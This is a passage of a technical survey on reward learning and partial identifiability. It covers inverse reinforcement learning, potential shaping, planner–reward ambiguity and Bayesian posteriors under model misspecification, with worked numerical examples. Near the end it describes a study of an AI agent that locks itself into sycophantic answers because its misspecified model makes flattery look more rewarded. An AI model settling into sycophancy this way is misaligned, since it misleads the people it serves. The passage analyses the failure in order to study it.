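Liao and Simoni (2013), in *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function*, prove that this pattern holds for a large class of economic models. The posterior concentrates around the true identified set as data accumulate. In the limit of unlimited data, the prior still determines which parts of the set are more probable, but it does not affect where the set's edges lie.

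When β is known, a 95% credible interval contains the true θ about 95% of the time for any person, by the Bernstein-von Mises theorem. When β is unknown, as here, the narrowest 95% interval tends to the range from 0.5 to 1.79. If a person's real values are θ = 1.9 and β = 0.53, the interval will miss the true θ every time once there is enough data. Liao and Simoni find that in large samples credible sets for a partially identified parameter are smaller than the sets that would guarantee coverage. Credible sets for the identified set itself do have the right coverage, and computing them requires no prior on where in the set the truth lies. In this example, the learner's evidence supports the claim that θ is between 0.5 and 2.

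### Rewards that sequential behaviour cannot separate

Behaviour leaves more of the reward undetermined when people make a sequence of decisions. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out the most extreme case in 2000, a reward of zero everywhere. If the learner assumes only that the person behaves optimally, this reward fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal. Early algorithms dealt with this by looking for a reward under which the observed policy beat the alternatives by as much as possible. The zero reward is not a serious problem for the Boltzmann model, because under that model a zero reward implies that people choose at random.

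Potential shaping is harder to get rid of. It adds to a reward a term that rises and falls with the state in such a way that optimal behaviour is unchanged:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here s is the current state, a is the action, and s′ is the next state. The potential Φ can assign any number to each state, except that it must be zero at terminal states. Along a sequence of steps, the potential added on entering a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it, so the discounted total reward from a starting state s₀ changes by −Φ(s₀), whatever the person does. The optimal Q-values in a state all change by the same amount, so the differences between them, and therefore the Boltzmann choice probabilities, stay the same.

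Suppose a person at home can stay there or go out to the street. From the street, they can go back home or enter a café, which ends the episode. Let β = 1 and γ = 0.9, and let entering the café give a reward of 10 and every other action a reward of 0. At home, the person goes out 71% of the time, and in the street, they enter the café 87% of the time. All three columns of rewards below produce exactly these percentages.

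| Step | True reward | Shaped, with Φ(street) = 5 | Where the posterior mean settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | −0.96 |
| Home to street | 0 | 4.5 | −0.86 |
| Street to home | 0 | −5 | −1.07 |
| Street to café | 10 | 5 | 0.29 |

In the middle column, the person seems to enjoy going out for its own sake. The last column shows the posterior mean that a learner reaches with unlimited data if it starts with independent normal priors for the four rewards, all with mean 0 and the same spread. These priors favour rewards near 0, so the posterior mean converges to the rewards that fit the behaviour with the smallest sum of squares. They describe the person who loves coffee as someone who mildly dislikes being anywhere else. An agent acting on these rewards in the same town would still send the person for coffee, but the rewards are a very inaccurate description of what the person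 values.

Economists faced the same problem in dynamic discrete choice, which infers preferences from sequences of decisions, such as when to buy or trade in a car. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the identification results in that field to the 1990s and show that they closely match those in machine learning. Behaviour reveals only differences between Q-values in the same state. On a five-by-five grid with four moves per square, there are 100 rewards to learn, but the choice probabilities supply only 75 independent numbers, which leaves the potentials of the 25 squares undetermined.

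Rawat and Rust also describe a reward that, in their model, always reproduces the observed behaviour perfectly. The reward for each action is the logarithm of its observed choice probability. This is a shaped version of the true reward, with the person's own expected future value as the potential, so the reward for each step already includes everything the person expects to follow from it.

Economists usually solve this by assuming a value for the reward of one action in every state. In the town, assuming that staying at home and going back home are both worth 0 would recover the true rewards exactly. Rawat and Rust call such assumptions "far from innocuous", because a wrong one gives wrong rewards that fit the behaviour just as well.

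Economists' standard model attributes the randomness in choices to passing tastes that the observer can't see, and assumes the person always picks what is best given those tastes. The same Boltzmann formula follows if the tastes have a particular distribution. Under this model, someone who picks the second option 26.9% of the time has made no mistakes. The formula fits equally well if those choices were mistakes, so a system meant to help the person can't tell from the fit whether to correct the choices or respect them.

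### What each kind of evidence leaves open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out the identified set for many kinds of evidence. They treat a source of evidence as a function of the reward and find all the changes to the reward that leave the function's output unchanged. They allow the reward of a step to depend on where the step leads, which adds another ambiguity. If an action leads to sunshine or rain with equal probability, rewards of 10 and 0 have the same expected value as 5 and 5, so an observer can't tell them apart by seeing someone choose that action.

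In the table, a trajectory is a complete run of states and actions from a possible starting state, and a fragment is any stretch of behaviour, however short. The results assume unlimited data and a learner that knows how the environment works and, where choices are noisy, also knows β.

| Evidence | Changes to the reward that it cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann comparisons of fragments | Rewards for impossible steps |
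| Exact total reward of each trajectory | Potential shaping with a potential of zero at every starting state; rewards for steps nobody can reach |
| Boltzmann comparisons of trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting states; rewards for steps nobody can reach |
| Preferences between lotteries over trajectories | The same changes as for Boltzmann comparisons of trajectories, and multiplication by a positive number |
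| Error-free comparisons of fragments | Multiplication by a positive number and rewards for impossible steps; in some environments, much more |
| A Boltzmann-rational policy | Any potential shaping; shifts between chance outcomes that keep the expected reward |
| An optimal policy that uses every best action | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |

Comparisons seem to determine the reward much better than demonstrations do. People's comparisons of short fragments of behaviour can determine the reward of every possible step, because a person can compare a single step with doing nothing. In the town, someone could judge whether walking to the street is better than not walking at all, and potential shaping would change the answer.

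In the table, noisy comparisons also reveal more than perfect ones, because under the Boltzmann model people's mistakes show how strong a preference is, as in the running example. Skalse and colleagues warn that this advantage depends on the exact form of the noise. It also requires people to judge the same pair enough times for the learner to know the choice probability. If β is unknown, the scale of the reward becomes undetermined in the Boltzmann rows as well.

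The catalogue therefore describes the best case. Its identified sets are correct only when people choose in the way the learner assumes, and Skalse and colleagues point out that human demonstrations are rarely optimal or Boltzmann-rational.

### When the learner does not know how people plan

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) drop that assumption altogether. They describe a person by a planner and a reward. The planner is a function that takes a reward and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. The learner is given the exact policy and has to infer which planner and reward produced it.

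Without restrictions on the planner, every reward fits. For any policy and any reward, one can define a planner that returns that policy no matter what reward it receives. Three simple pairs fit every policy:

- a planner that always returns the observed policy, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else;
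- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward.

On these readings the person wants nothing, is perfectly rational, or gets everything wrong. More generally, if a planner p and a reward R fit the behaviour, so do the reward −R and a planner that flips the sign of its reward and then does what p does. The case of β = 1 and β = −1 is a small example. Watching the person in more environments can remove the ambiguity due to potential shaping, but it need not remove this one, because a wrong reward can still be paired with a planner that fits the behaviour in the new environments.

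Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the sign problem with a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and decides to call. She may want to win money and judge from the cards that she is ahead. Or she may want to flatter her opponent Bob by losing to him, and judge from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. Her call is consistent with both rewards, even though they are exact opposites in this situation.

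Armstrong and Mindermann argued that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the contrived planners, although it does rule out contrived hypotheses in most inference problems. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Anyone who has a program for a planner and reward that fit the behaviour can add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward, which gives the policy. A few more instructions turn the policy into any of the three pairs above. In a reasonable programming language, those pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits. Flipping both signs also takes only a few instructions, so the opposite reward is about as simple as the true one.

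A simplicity prior halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit in its program. If flipping the signs adds seven bits, the opposite reward starts at odds of 1 to 128 against the true one, close to the 1% in the running example, and behaviour can never change those odds. The practical importance of the result depends on how many bits the flip adds. At 30 bits, the odds would be about 1 to a billion, and a designer might accept them.

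The three contrived pairs could be a far more serious problem, but the argument for this is weaker. These pairs would dominate the posterior only if the true planner and reward took many more bits to describe than the policy alone. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that they do. They argue that an accurate account of a person must include the exact strength of each bias, and even the reason irrelevant numbers shift what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. They add that judgements of what counts as irrational vary between cultures and even within one person, so these judgements can't be determined from the policy alone.

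One could reply that if a brain computes its behaviour from something like goals and a planning process, describing those may be the shortest way to describe the behaviour. The correct pair of goals and planning process would then be among the simplest, although the contrived pairs would still be only a few bits more complex. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so a proof is unlikely to settle this part of the dispute. Either way, simplicity alone is a poor basis for certainty about what somebody wants.

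### Whether modest assumptions are enough

Few people would design a learner that gave weight to every possible planner, and the usual reply is that some modest assumptions about human error should make the reward identifiable again. Armstrong and Mindermann share that hope, writing that with "some minimal assumptions" about planner and reward, enough data might determine the rest.

The reply works in small cases. Assuming that β is positive removes the opposite reward from the running example. If the learner also knows that some other pair of options differs in reward by exactly 1, and that β is the same for both pairs, it can find β from the person's choices between that other pair, and then find θ. The reply also works in the earlier result on fitting a line with errors whose distribution is unknown but symmetric.

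The assumption that β is the same for every comparison carries much of the weight here, and people may not satisfy it. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, studies a person with limited attention, for whom the log-odds of choosing the first option are

log-odds = η + β·θ.

As before, θ is the difference in reward, but now β measures how much attention the person gives to this comparison. The default η covers influences unrelated to reward, such as the order or format of the options. If people pick one of two answers 52.5% of the time, the log-odds are 0.1. The answers could be nearly equal, with θ = 0.1 and β = 1, or one could be much better in a way that readers rarely notice, with θ = 5 and β = 0.02. The second case might arise when people compare a correct answer with a fluent one that contains a subtle but serious error, and a standard reward model would treat the flawed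 answer as almost as good as the correct one.

Xing proves that comparisons can't separate reward, attention and defaults. The proof is short. Choose any rewards whatever and any levels of attention, and set the default for each pair to make up the difference between β·θ and the observed log-odds. The data then fit exactly. The Fisher information shows the same thing locally. With η known to be 0, and θ = 1 and β = 1, the information matrix for θ and β is

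0.197 × [1 1; 1 1].

This matrix has determinant zero. A small rise in θ with an equal fall in β leaves the choice probability unchanged to first order, so the data carry no information in that direction. More comparisons only scale the matrix, so its determinant remains zero.

How much of the reward comparisons determine therefore depends on how much the learner assumes. The table applies when the comparisons link all the options and there are enough of them for the learner to know every choice probability.

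| Assumption about the person | What comparisons determine |
|---|---|
| Attention and defaults can both vary freely | Nothing about the reward |
| No defaults; attention varies but is never negative | Which option is better in each compared pair, unless the choices split evenly |
| No defaults; attention is positive and the same for every pair | All reward differences, up to a common scale |
| No defaults; attention is the same for every pair and the learner knows it | All reward differences |

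The reply is partly right, because each assumption helps identify the reward. Ruling out defaults and negative attention is enough to recover the direction of most preferences. But a learner must assume considerably more to recover their strength, which it would need, for instance, to weigh one person's large loss against another's small gain.

A model that assumes equal attention can even rank options in the wrong order when attention varies. In an example from Xing, options A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The log-odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C, where ε is a small positive number. The last is the largest because people pay most attention when comparing B with C. The majority prefers the option with the higher reward in every pair, but the best Bradley-Terry fit gives A a score of about 2.67ε and B about 3.33ε, so it ranks B first.

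We can at least test this assumption. If attention is equal and there are no defaults, the log-odds around any cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, must add up to zero. In the example they add up to 5ε. Xing ran a test of this sort on 15,001 decisive votes covering 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two language models. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average, and would reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time.

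That is fairly good evidence that no single set of scores generated those votes, though the misfit is small and counting ties as half-wins weakens the evidence. It is much weaker evidence about attention, because the votes pool many people and prompts, and pooling alone can create cycles. Passing the test wouldn't prove much either, since a consistent preference for a familiar format adds up to zero around every cycle and is counted as part of the reward.

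A perceptual experiment that Xing reanalysed gives more direct evidence that β varies. In it, 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, and the slope that corresponds to β ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across participants. People also took longer over close calls, averaging 2.2 seconds for ties and 1.4 seconds for the largest differences, so response times carried information about the size of a difference beyond what single choices gave. The task had right answers and did not involve preferences, which limits what it can show about feedback on language models.

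### Priors that identify what behaviour does not

Xing concludes that a Bayesian prior can't by itself recover the true reward from comparisons. That is correct for a prior that leaves attention and defaults unrestricted, but some priors make the posterior concentrate even when the likelihood doesn't identify the reward. Florens and Simoni show when this happens. The prior has to give probability zero to enough parameters that no two of the remaining ones predict the same data.

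The easy way to meet this condition is to choose a prior that excludes the rivals. If observations reveal only the sum of two unknown numbers, a prior that assigns probability one to the two being equal will identify both. Similarly, when the data confine a quantity to an interval, a prior that places it exactly at the midpoint makes the posterior concentrate there. Florens and Simoni call such identification artificial because the data do not help select the point.

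They also describe priors that identify the parameters without fixing any of their values in advance. Suppose one person chooses repeatedly from each of many pairs of options, always with the same β. The learner assumes that the reward differences θ₁, θ₂, … across pairs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For each pair it learns only the product βθᵢ. But the average of θᵢ² over many pairs tends to 1, so the average of (βθᵢ)² tends to β². This gives the size of β, and dividing by it gives the size of every θᵢ. The method works with almost any prior for β, but a single pair would not be enough. Florens and Simoni prove a result of the same form for a random function with an unknown variance.

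The learner can separate β from the θᵢ only by assuming how much reward differences vary across pairs, and the choices can't confirm that assumption. If the learner assumes a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is 2, its estimate of β will be twice the real value and its estimate of each θᵢ will be half the real one, but these estimates will still fit all of the person's choices perfectly.

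Even then, the sign of β remains undetermined. A normal distribution centred on zero is unchanged when every θᵢ changes sign, so a 1% probability that β is negative remains 1% after infinitely many pairs. To rule out a negative β, the learner needs an assumption about what people generally want, such as that they prefer the cheaper of two similar products on average. If the person's choices across many pairs then lean towards the cheaper product, the probability of a negative β falls to zero. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions. They argue that people must share them, because people often agree about what somebody else wants and could not have learned how to tell by observing behaviour. A learner that makes such an assumption will become certain of the sign of β, but it will be certain of the wrong sign if the person really does prefer to pay more.

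## The view that the posterior can settle on the wrong reward

The assumptions about people that a learner uses to identify their rewards may be false. Its posterior can then concentrate on the wrong reward as quickly as it would on the right one. People who stress this danger point out that the agent then has no sign of its error, whereas with a wide posterior it could at least tell that it was uncertain.

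A false human model can make the posterior settle on the wrong reward in two ways. A false reward in the hypothesis space may reproduce the person's behaviour exactly. Alternatively, no reward in the space may reproduce the behaviour, but the posterior must still assign all its probability to rewards in that space.

### A false reward that fits perfectly

In the running example, the learner that wrongly fixes β at 2 settles on θ = 0.5. The Fisher information is 2² × 0.197 = 0.786 per choice, so after 10,000 choices the posterior standard deviation is 1/√7,864 = 0.011. The true value lies about 44 standard deviations from the centre of the posterior.

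Under this human model, θ = 1 would mean that the person picks the first option 88.1% of the time, which lowers its log-likelihood by 0.083 nats per choice. Over 10,000 choices, the evidence against the true reward reaches a factor of about e^826, too large for any reasonable prior to outweigh.

The choices do not show that anything is wrong, because the learner's predictions are exact and the width of its posterior matches the sampling error of the estimate. Over many repetitions, about 95% of the learner's 95% intervals contain 0.5, and almost none contain 1.

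Halving every reward is often harmless because the best action stays the same, but it does harm when the agent weighs the inferred reward against something it measures in another way. Suppose an assistant can get the person the first option instead of the second, at a known loss to them of 0.7. This is worth doing if θ = 1, but an assistant that has settled on θ = 0.5 will refuse.

Uneven attention can lead a learner to rank options in the wrong order, as in the earlier example with three options. It can also make the learner misjudge which of two preferences matters more. Suppose the person cares three times as much about a second pair of options, with θ = 3, but finds the comparison confusing, so that β = 0.25. They choose the better option in that pair 67.9% of the time. A learner that assumes β = 1 throughout infers differences of 1 for the first pair and 0.75 for the second. If it can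 satisfy only one of these preferences, it will choose the less important one, even though it predicts both sets of choices perfectly.

### How evidence selects among hypotheses that are all false

A short calculation shows what happens when no hypothesis fits. Let P be the real distribution of the person's choices, and let P₁ and P₂ be the distributions that two hypotheses predict. After n independent choices x₁, …, xₙ, Bayes' rule gives

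log posterior odds = log prior odds + Σ ln(P₁(xᵢ)/P₂(xᵢ)).

Each choice adds one term to the sum. The average size of a term, over choices drawn from P, is

E[ln(P₁/P₂)] = E[ln(P/P₂)] − E[ln(P/P₁)] = KL(P‖P₂) − KL(P‖P₁).

By the law of large numbers, the log-odds therefore grow as about n times the difference between the two KL divergences. The odds in favor of the hypothesis with the smaller divergence grow exponentially with n, even if that hypothesis describes the person poorly.

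Suppose the learner correctly assumes β = 1 but considers only θ = 0 and θ = 2. Relative to the true θ = 1, θ = 0 loses an average of 0.111 nats of log-likelihood per choice and θ = 2 loses 0.083, a difference of 0.028. After 10,000 choices, the log-odds favour θ = 2 by about 283 nats, with a standard deviation of 89, so the learner is practically certain that the preference is twice as strong as it really is. If the person had picked the first option 71% of the time instead of 73.1%, the learner would eventually have become just as certain that they were indifferent.

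Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, gave the general result that, under certain conditions, nearly all the posterior probability ends up in a set he called the asymptotic carrier, which depends on the model, the support of the prior and the real distribution of the data. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) gives a modern statement, in which this set consists of the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the real distribution, provided the learner's actions do not affect the evidence. If the model is correct and identifiable, the set contains only the true hypothesis.

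The problem remains even with a continuous range of rewards. Suppose the person chooses between one unit of each of two goods half the time and between two units of each the other half. The first good is worth 1 more per unit than the second, but the person gives the larger choices half as much attention, so β is 1 for one unit and 0.5 for two. They therefore pick the first good 73.1% of the time in both cases.

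A learner that assumes β = 1 throughout predicts log-odds of θ for one unit and 2θ for two. It would need θ = 1 to fit the small choices and θ = 0.5 to fit the large ones. The posterior concentrates on the best-fitting value, about θ = 0.61, which predicts 65% for the small choices and 77% for the large ones. This value understates the person's preference by almost 40%.

### A posterior that never settles

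Berk noted that the asymptotic carrier may contain several points and gave an example in which the posterior never converges to any distribution over them. The earlier example of the indifferent person, whose learner considers only θ = 1 and θ = −1, is a simple case. The KL divergence from the person's true choice probabilities to each hypothesis's predictions is 0.120 nats per choice, so neither hypothesis has a lasting advantage.

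The log-odds take steps of 1 up or down at random. After 10,000 choices, their average distance from zero is √(2 × 10,000/π), or about 80 nats. (The figure of about 100 given earlier is the root-mean-square distance.)

After 10,000 choices, the learner is more than 99% sure of one of the two false hypotheses in about 96% of such records, so an observer would probably think that the posterior had settled. The log-odds always return to zero eventually, but there is an even chance that they do not do so while the record grows from 10,000 choices to 20,000.

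An exact tie like this is unusual. If the person picked the first option 51% of the time, the log-odds would drift towards θ = 1 by 0.02 nats per choice, and the posterior would eventually concentrate there. The drift would take about 2,500 choices to match the typical size of the random fluctuations, and until then the learner could still switch from one confident conclusion to another. Adding θ = 0 to the hypothesis space would solve the problem, because one of the hypotheses would then be true.

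### What the theorems guarantee

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the theory to models with infinitely many unknowns. Their main conditions resemble Schwartz's. The prior must put enough probability on hypotheses that predict nearly as well as the best-fitting one, and the hypothesis space must not be too complex. They measure complexity by the number of suitable convex sets needed to cover the hypotheses at a given distance from the best one. Under these and some technical conditions, the theorem shows that the posterior concentrates on the best-fitting hypothesis and gives the rate at which it does so.

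In one application, Kleijn and van der Vaart consider a learner that fits a curve to noisy measurements and wrongly assumes that the errors are normally distributed. They show that its posterior can still concentrate on the true curve, as long as the errors are not systematically positive or negative. The earlier result on numerical ratings only allowed the learner to leave the error distribution open.

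Even when the posterior has the right centre, its width may be wrong. In *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012), the posterior in a smooth model approaches a normal distribution around the maximum-likelihood estimate. For a single unknown, its variance is

1/(n·V),

where V is the curvature of the KL divergence at the best-fitting value. The estimate itself varies from one data set to another with variance

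S/(n·V²),

where S is the variance of the slope of the log-likelihood for one observation. In a correct model S equals V, so the two variances agree. In a false model they can differ by any factor.

Kleijn and van der Vaart illustrate this with a learner that estimates an average and assumes the measurements have variance 1. If the real variance is 4, the learner's 95% intervals contain the true average only 67% of the time, and if it is 100, only 16% of the time. If the real variance is below 1, the intervals are too wide.

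Something similar can happen with choices. Suppose in the running example, with β = 1 known, the person makes a decision and then repeats it nine times out of habit. The learner treats all ten choices as independent. Its posterior still concentrates on the true θ, but 10,000 choices contain only 1,000 separate decisions. The posterior standard deviation is 0.023, while the estimate's actual standard deviation is 0.071, so a 95% interval contains the true value only about 46% of the time. More data doesn't improve this coverage, because both standard deviations shrink at the same rate.

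### Missing even the best-fitting hypothesis

A learner with a false model usually ends up at the best-fitting hypothesis when there are only a few unknowns, but it can fail to do so when the hypothesis space is very rich.

When a model contains the truth, the likelihood ratio of any other hypothesis to the true one has an expected value of at most 1. This limits how often false hypotheses can look good by luck. No such limit applies to the ratio of a worse false hypothesis to a better one. In the example with θ = 0 and θ = 2, the ratio of the worse hypothesis to the better one averages

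0.731 × 0.5/0.881 + 0.269 × 0.5/0.119 = 1.54 per choice.

Over n choices the expected ratio is 1.54ⁿ, although the ratio tends to zero with probability 1. The expectation comes from a few improbable records on which the ratio is very large. This hardly matters with two hypotheses, but with infinitely many, different hypotheses can have large ratios on different records, so there may be a hypothesis with a large ratio for every record.

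Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, show by example that the posterior can fail to concentrate near the best-fitting hypothesis even when the prior puts probability there. Under the same condition on the prior, they prove that the posterior probability of a convex set of hypotheses goes to zero if the KL divergences of its members all exceed the minimum by some fixed amount. A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members.

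The set of Boltzmann models of a person is generally not convex. In the example with one and two units, an even mixture of θ = 0 and θ = 2 predicts 69% for the small choices and 74% for the large ones, and no single θ predicts both. The mixture's predictions are also much closer to the real 73.1% than those of the best single reward, with a loss of 0.002 nats per choice instead of 0.010. With only one unknown, the posterior still settles on θ = 0.61. In a richer space, a learner can predict more accurately by keeping its probability spread over many bad hypotheses.

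Grünwald and Langford proved in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* that such a failure can persist however much data the learner sees. Their learner predicts a label of 0 or 1 using an infinite list of classifiers, each of which reads its prediction off a different feature. It assumes that each classifier has the same chance of error on every example. One good classifier errs 20% of the time. The others might err 35% of the time, but unevenly, since they are always right on the easy 30% of examples and guess at random on the hard 70%.

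After 100 examples, the probability that a given bad classifier has been right on all 70 or so hard ones is 2⁻⁷⁰, so there is a good chance that at least one of the first 2⁷⁰ bad classifiers on the list has a perfect record. If the prior falls off slowly, being that far down the list carries a penalty of about 70 bits of prior probability. The good classifier has made about 20 errors, which carry a penalty of about 72 bits. Both penalties grow in proportion to the number of examples, so in a long enough record some bad classifier always ends up with a higher posterior probability than the good one. Its perfect record is due to luck, and it will get 35% of new examples wrong.

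Grünwald and Langford show that when the best possible error rate is 20%, the single most probable classifier can stay near 36% error for any amount of data. In a variant of the design, predictions averaged over the whole posterior stay near 25.9% error. This happens even if the prior probability that each classifier is the best is exactly right. A simple non-Bayesian rule, which adds a penalty for low prior probability to each classifier's observed error rate, does converge to the best classifier.

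The result requires an infinite set of classifiers. With a finite set of size N, the analysis predicts the problem only while there are fewer than about log₂ N examples, which is 20 for a million classifiers. The damage is small when the best classifier is nearly perfect. If that classifier errs 1% of the time, the long-run average error of the Bayesian predictions cannot exceed about 8%.

A reward learner could have the same difficulty if it allowed a vast number of possible reward features and assumed the same β for easy and hard choices. It might then attribute mistakes on hard choices to features the person doesn't care about. This extrapolates from classification, but people probably make most of their mistakes on hard choices.

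In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014; shorter journal version 2017), Grünwald and van Ommen found the same behaviour in a more natural setting, by simulation rather than proof. Their learner fits a curve that predicts Y from X. For each data point, they toss a fair coin. On heads, X is uniform between −1 and 1, and Y is pure noise around 0. On tails, both X and Y are exactly 0. The learner can use polynomials of any degree up to 50 but assumes the noise has the same variance everywhere.

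The best-fitting hypothesis is the flat line Y = 0, with half the variance of the noisy points. This line is also the true average of Y at every X, it belongs to the simplest model, and the prior gives that model substantial probability. Yet as the sample grows, the posterior moves towards increasingly complex models, which predict badly. After 100 points, the fitted curve bends to follow the noise. The points at zero cause the problem, even though they seem to be the easiest evidence for a flat line. A learner given only the noisy points, for which its assumptions hold, does very well.

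This happens again because a mixture can fit better than any of its members. A mixture of curves that agree near X = 0 and disagree elsewhere predicts low variance at 0 and high variance away from it, as in the data. The mixture predicts the probabilities of outcomes better than the flat line does, but its average curve is worse than the flat line.

In a variant with a single large model and a prior that favours small coefficients, the posterior does eventually settle on the flat line, but it needs far more data than a correct model would. The result shows that such failures can happen in an ordinary-looking problem, but Grünwald and van Ommen say that how often they occur with real data remains to be studied.

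### Tempering the likelihood

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to give the evidence less weight. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

posterior ∝ likelihood^η × prior.

Setting η = 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating, and setting η = 0 makes the learner ignore the data. Setting η = 0.5 makes 10,000 choices count as 5,000 if the evidence is independent and the prior is broad.

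Tempering, which raises the likelihood to a power η below 1, can restore the lost protection against luck. *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (Bochkina, 2022) reviews a condition under which the posterior can concentrate on the best-fitting hypothesis. For every other hypothesis, the likelihood ratio to the best one, once raised to the power η, must average at most 1. In the example with θ = 0 and θ = 2, this average is 1.54 without tempering and falls to 1 when η is about 0.07. At that η, the learner needs about 14 times as much evidence to reach a given level of certainty.

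The right value of η depends on how the model is wrong, which the learner does not know. Grünwald's SafeBayes method estimates η from the data. For each candidate η, the learner goes through the observations in order. At each step, it forms a tempered posterior from the observations so far and calculates the average loss from predicting the next one with a hypothesis drawn from that posterior. SafeBayes picks the η with the smallest total loss. Because the loss is calculated for each hypothesis separately and then averaged, a posterior does not score better when a mixture of its hypotheses fits better than the individual hypotheses do.

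In the regression problem, SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4 and predicted very well. Grünwald and van Ommen also tried choosing the equivalent of η by Bayesian methods, but this tempered the likelihood far too little.

Tempering can't repair the first error described in this section, a false reward that fits perfectly. With β fixed at 2 and a flat prior, the posterior peaks at θ = 0.5 for every positive η. Setting η = 0.5 widens the standard deviation to 0.016, which still leaves the truth 31 standard deviations away. Bringing the truth within two standard deviations would require an η of about 0.002, which would make 10,000 choices count as 20. By contrast, η = 0.1 exactly corrects the width for the person who repeats each decision out of habit.

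Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, tested four ways of choosing η. The table gives results for SafeBayes and generalized posterior calibration, which resamples the data and adjusts η until the credible sets contain the original estimate as often as they should. In the first problem, the amount of noise depends strongly on the situation. In the second, the learner fits a logistic curve of the wrong shape to patients' reports of feeling better, and tries to find how much improvement makes a patient more likely than not to notice.

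| Problem | Method | n = 100 | n = 200 | n = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven noise | SafeBayes | 87% | 86% | 84% |
| Uneven noise | Calibration | 98% | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong curve | SafeBayes | 75% | 56% | 29% |
| Wrong curve | Calibration | 74% | 53% | 24% |

*How often nominal 95% credible sets contained the true value, in the most severe version of each problem.*

In the first problem, the posterior has roughly the right centre and calibration fixes its width. In the second, the centre is wrong, so coverage gets worse as more data narrow the intervals. The other two methods did no better on the second problem, with coverage of 23% and 24% for 400 patients. When Wu and Martin changed only the shape of the noise in the regression problem and kept it independent of the situation, SafeBayes and calibration both reached about 95% coverage. This suggests that, for a reward learner, the exact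 distribution of people's errors may matter less than whether those errors depend on the options they are choosing between.

Wu and Martin solved the second problem by dropping the logistic curve. They defined the threshold directly as the one that best separates patients who felt better from those who didn't, and weighted each candidate threshold by how well it separated them. With calibration, coverage returned to about 96%, and the intervals became almost three times as wide. This approach works because the threshold can be found from enough patient reports without a model. Inferring a reward requires a model of how the person chooses, even when their choice probabilities are known exactly.

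### When the agent's actions produce the evidence

An assistant usually affects which choices a person faces, and so which evidence it receives. If its hypothesis space contains the truth, the true hypothesis has a KL divergence of zero whatever the assistant does. If the space omits the truth, the best-fitting reward can depend on the assistant's behaviour, because a false hypothesis may fit well under one pattern of actions and badly under another.

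In the example with one and two units, an assistant that only offers one-unit choices settles on θ = 1, and one that only offers two-unit choices settles on θ = 0.5. An even mixture of the two kinds of choice gives the θ = 0.61 calculated earlier.

Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, analyse such cases by tracking how often the agent has taken each action. Extending Berk's theorem, they prove that the posterior eventually concentrates, roughly, on the hypotheses that fit best given those frequencies. These beliefs guide the agent's next actions, which in turn change the frequencies. A generalised differential equation describes how the frequencies behave in the long run.

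Suppose the assistant offers two units whenever its estimate of θ is above 0.75, and otherwise offers one unit to save money. When its estimate is 1, it offers two units, and the resulting choices pull the estimate down towards 0.5. Once the estimate falls below 0.75, the assistant goes back to offering one unit, and the estimate rises again. The assistant never settles on one action, but the share of two-unit offers tends to about 23%, the mix at which the best-fitting θ is 0.75.

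Esponda and colleagues discuss a similar case that Nyarko published in 1991. A monopolist chooses between two prices and considers two models of demand, both false, and the price never converges. Because Esponda and colleagues focus on frequencies, they can describe regular patterns even in cases like this.

Other agents get stuck. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) studies an AI agent that can give sycophantic answers, which tell people what they want to hear, or another kind of answer. The agent's model has one unknown, q. It assumes that a sycophantic answer earns approval with probability q and the alternative with probability 1 − q. If the real probabilities are p_S and p_H, and the agent is sycophantic a fraction π of the time, the best-fitting value is

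q = π·p_S + (1 − π)·(1 − p_H).

Suppose sycophantic answers really earn approval 60% of the time and the alternative 70%. An agent that is always sycophantic learns q = 0.6, concludes that the alternative would succeed only 40% of the time, and never tries it. An agent that always gives the alternative learns q = 0.3 and sticks to the better answer. Both correctly predict how often their own answers earn approval. An agent that tried both equally often would learn q = 0.45, which is still false but enough to make it prefer the better answer.

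### Whether good predictions are enough

A common reply is that the best-fitting hypothesis is still the most useful one. It has the lowest expected log loss of any available hypothesis on new data from the same source. Grünwald and van Ommen add that in linear regression with a fixed noise variance, it also gives the smallest squared error. That may be enough for a shop that only wants to forecast what customers will buy.

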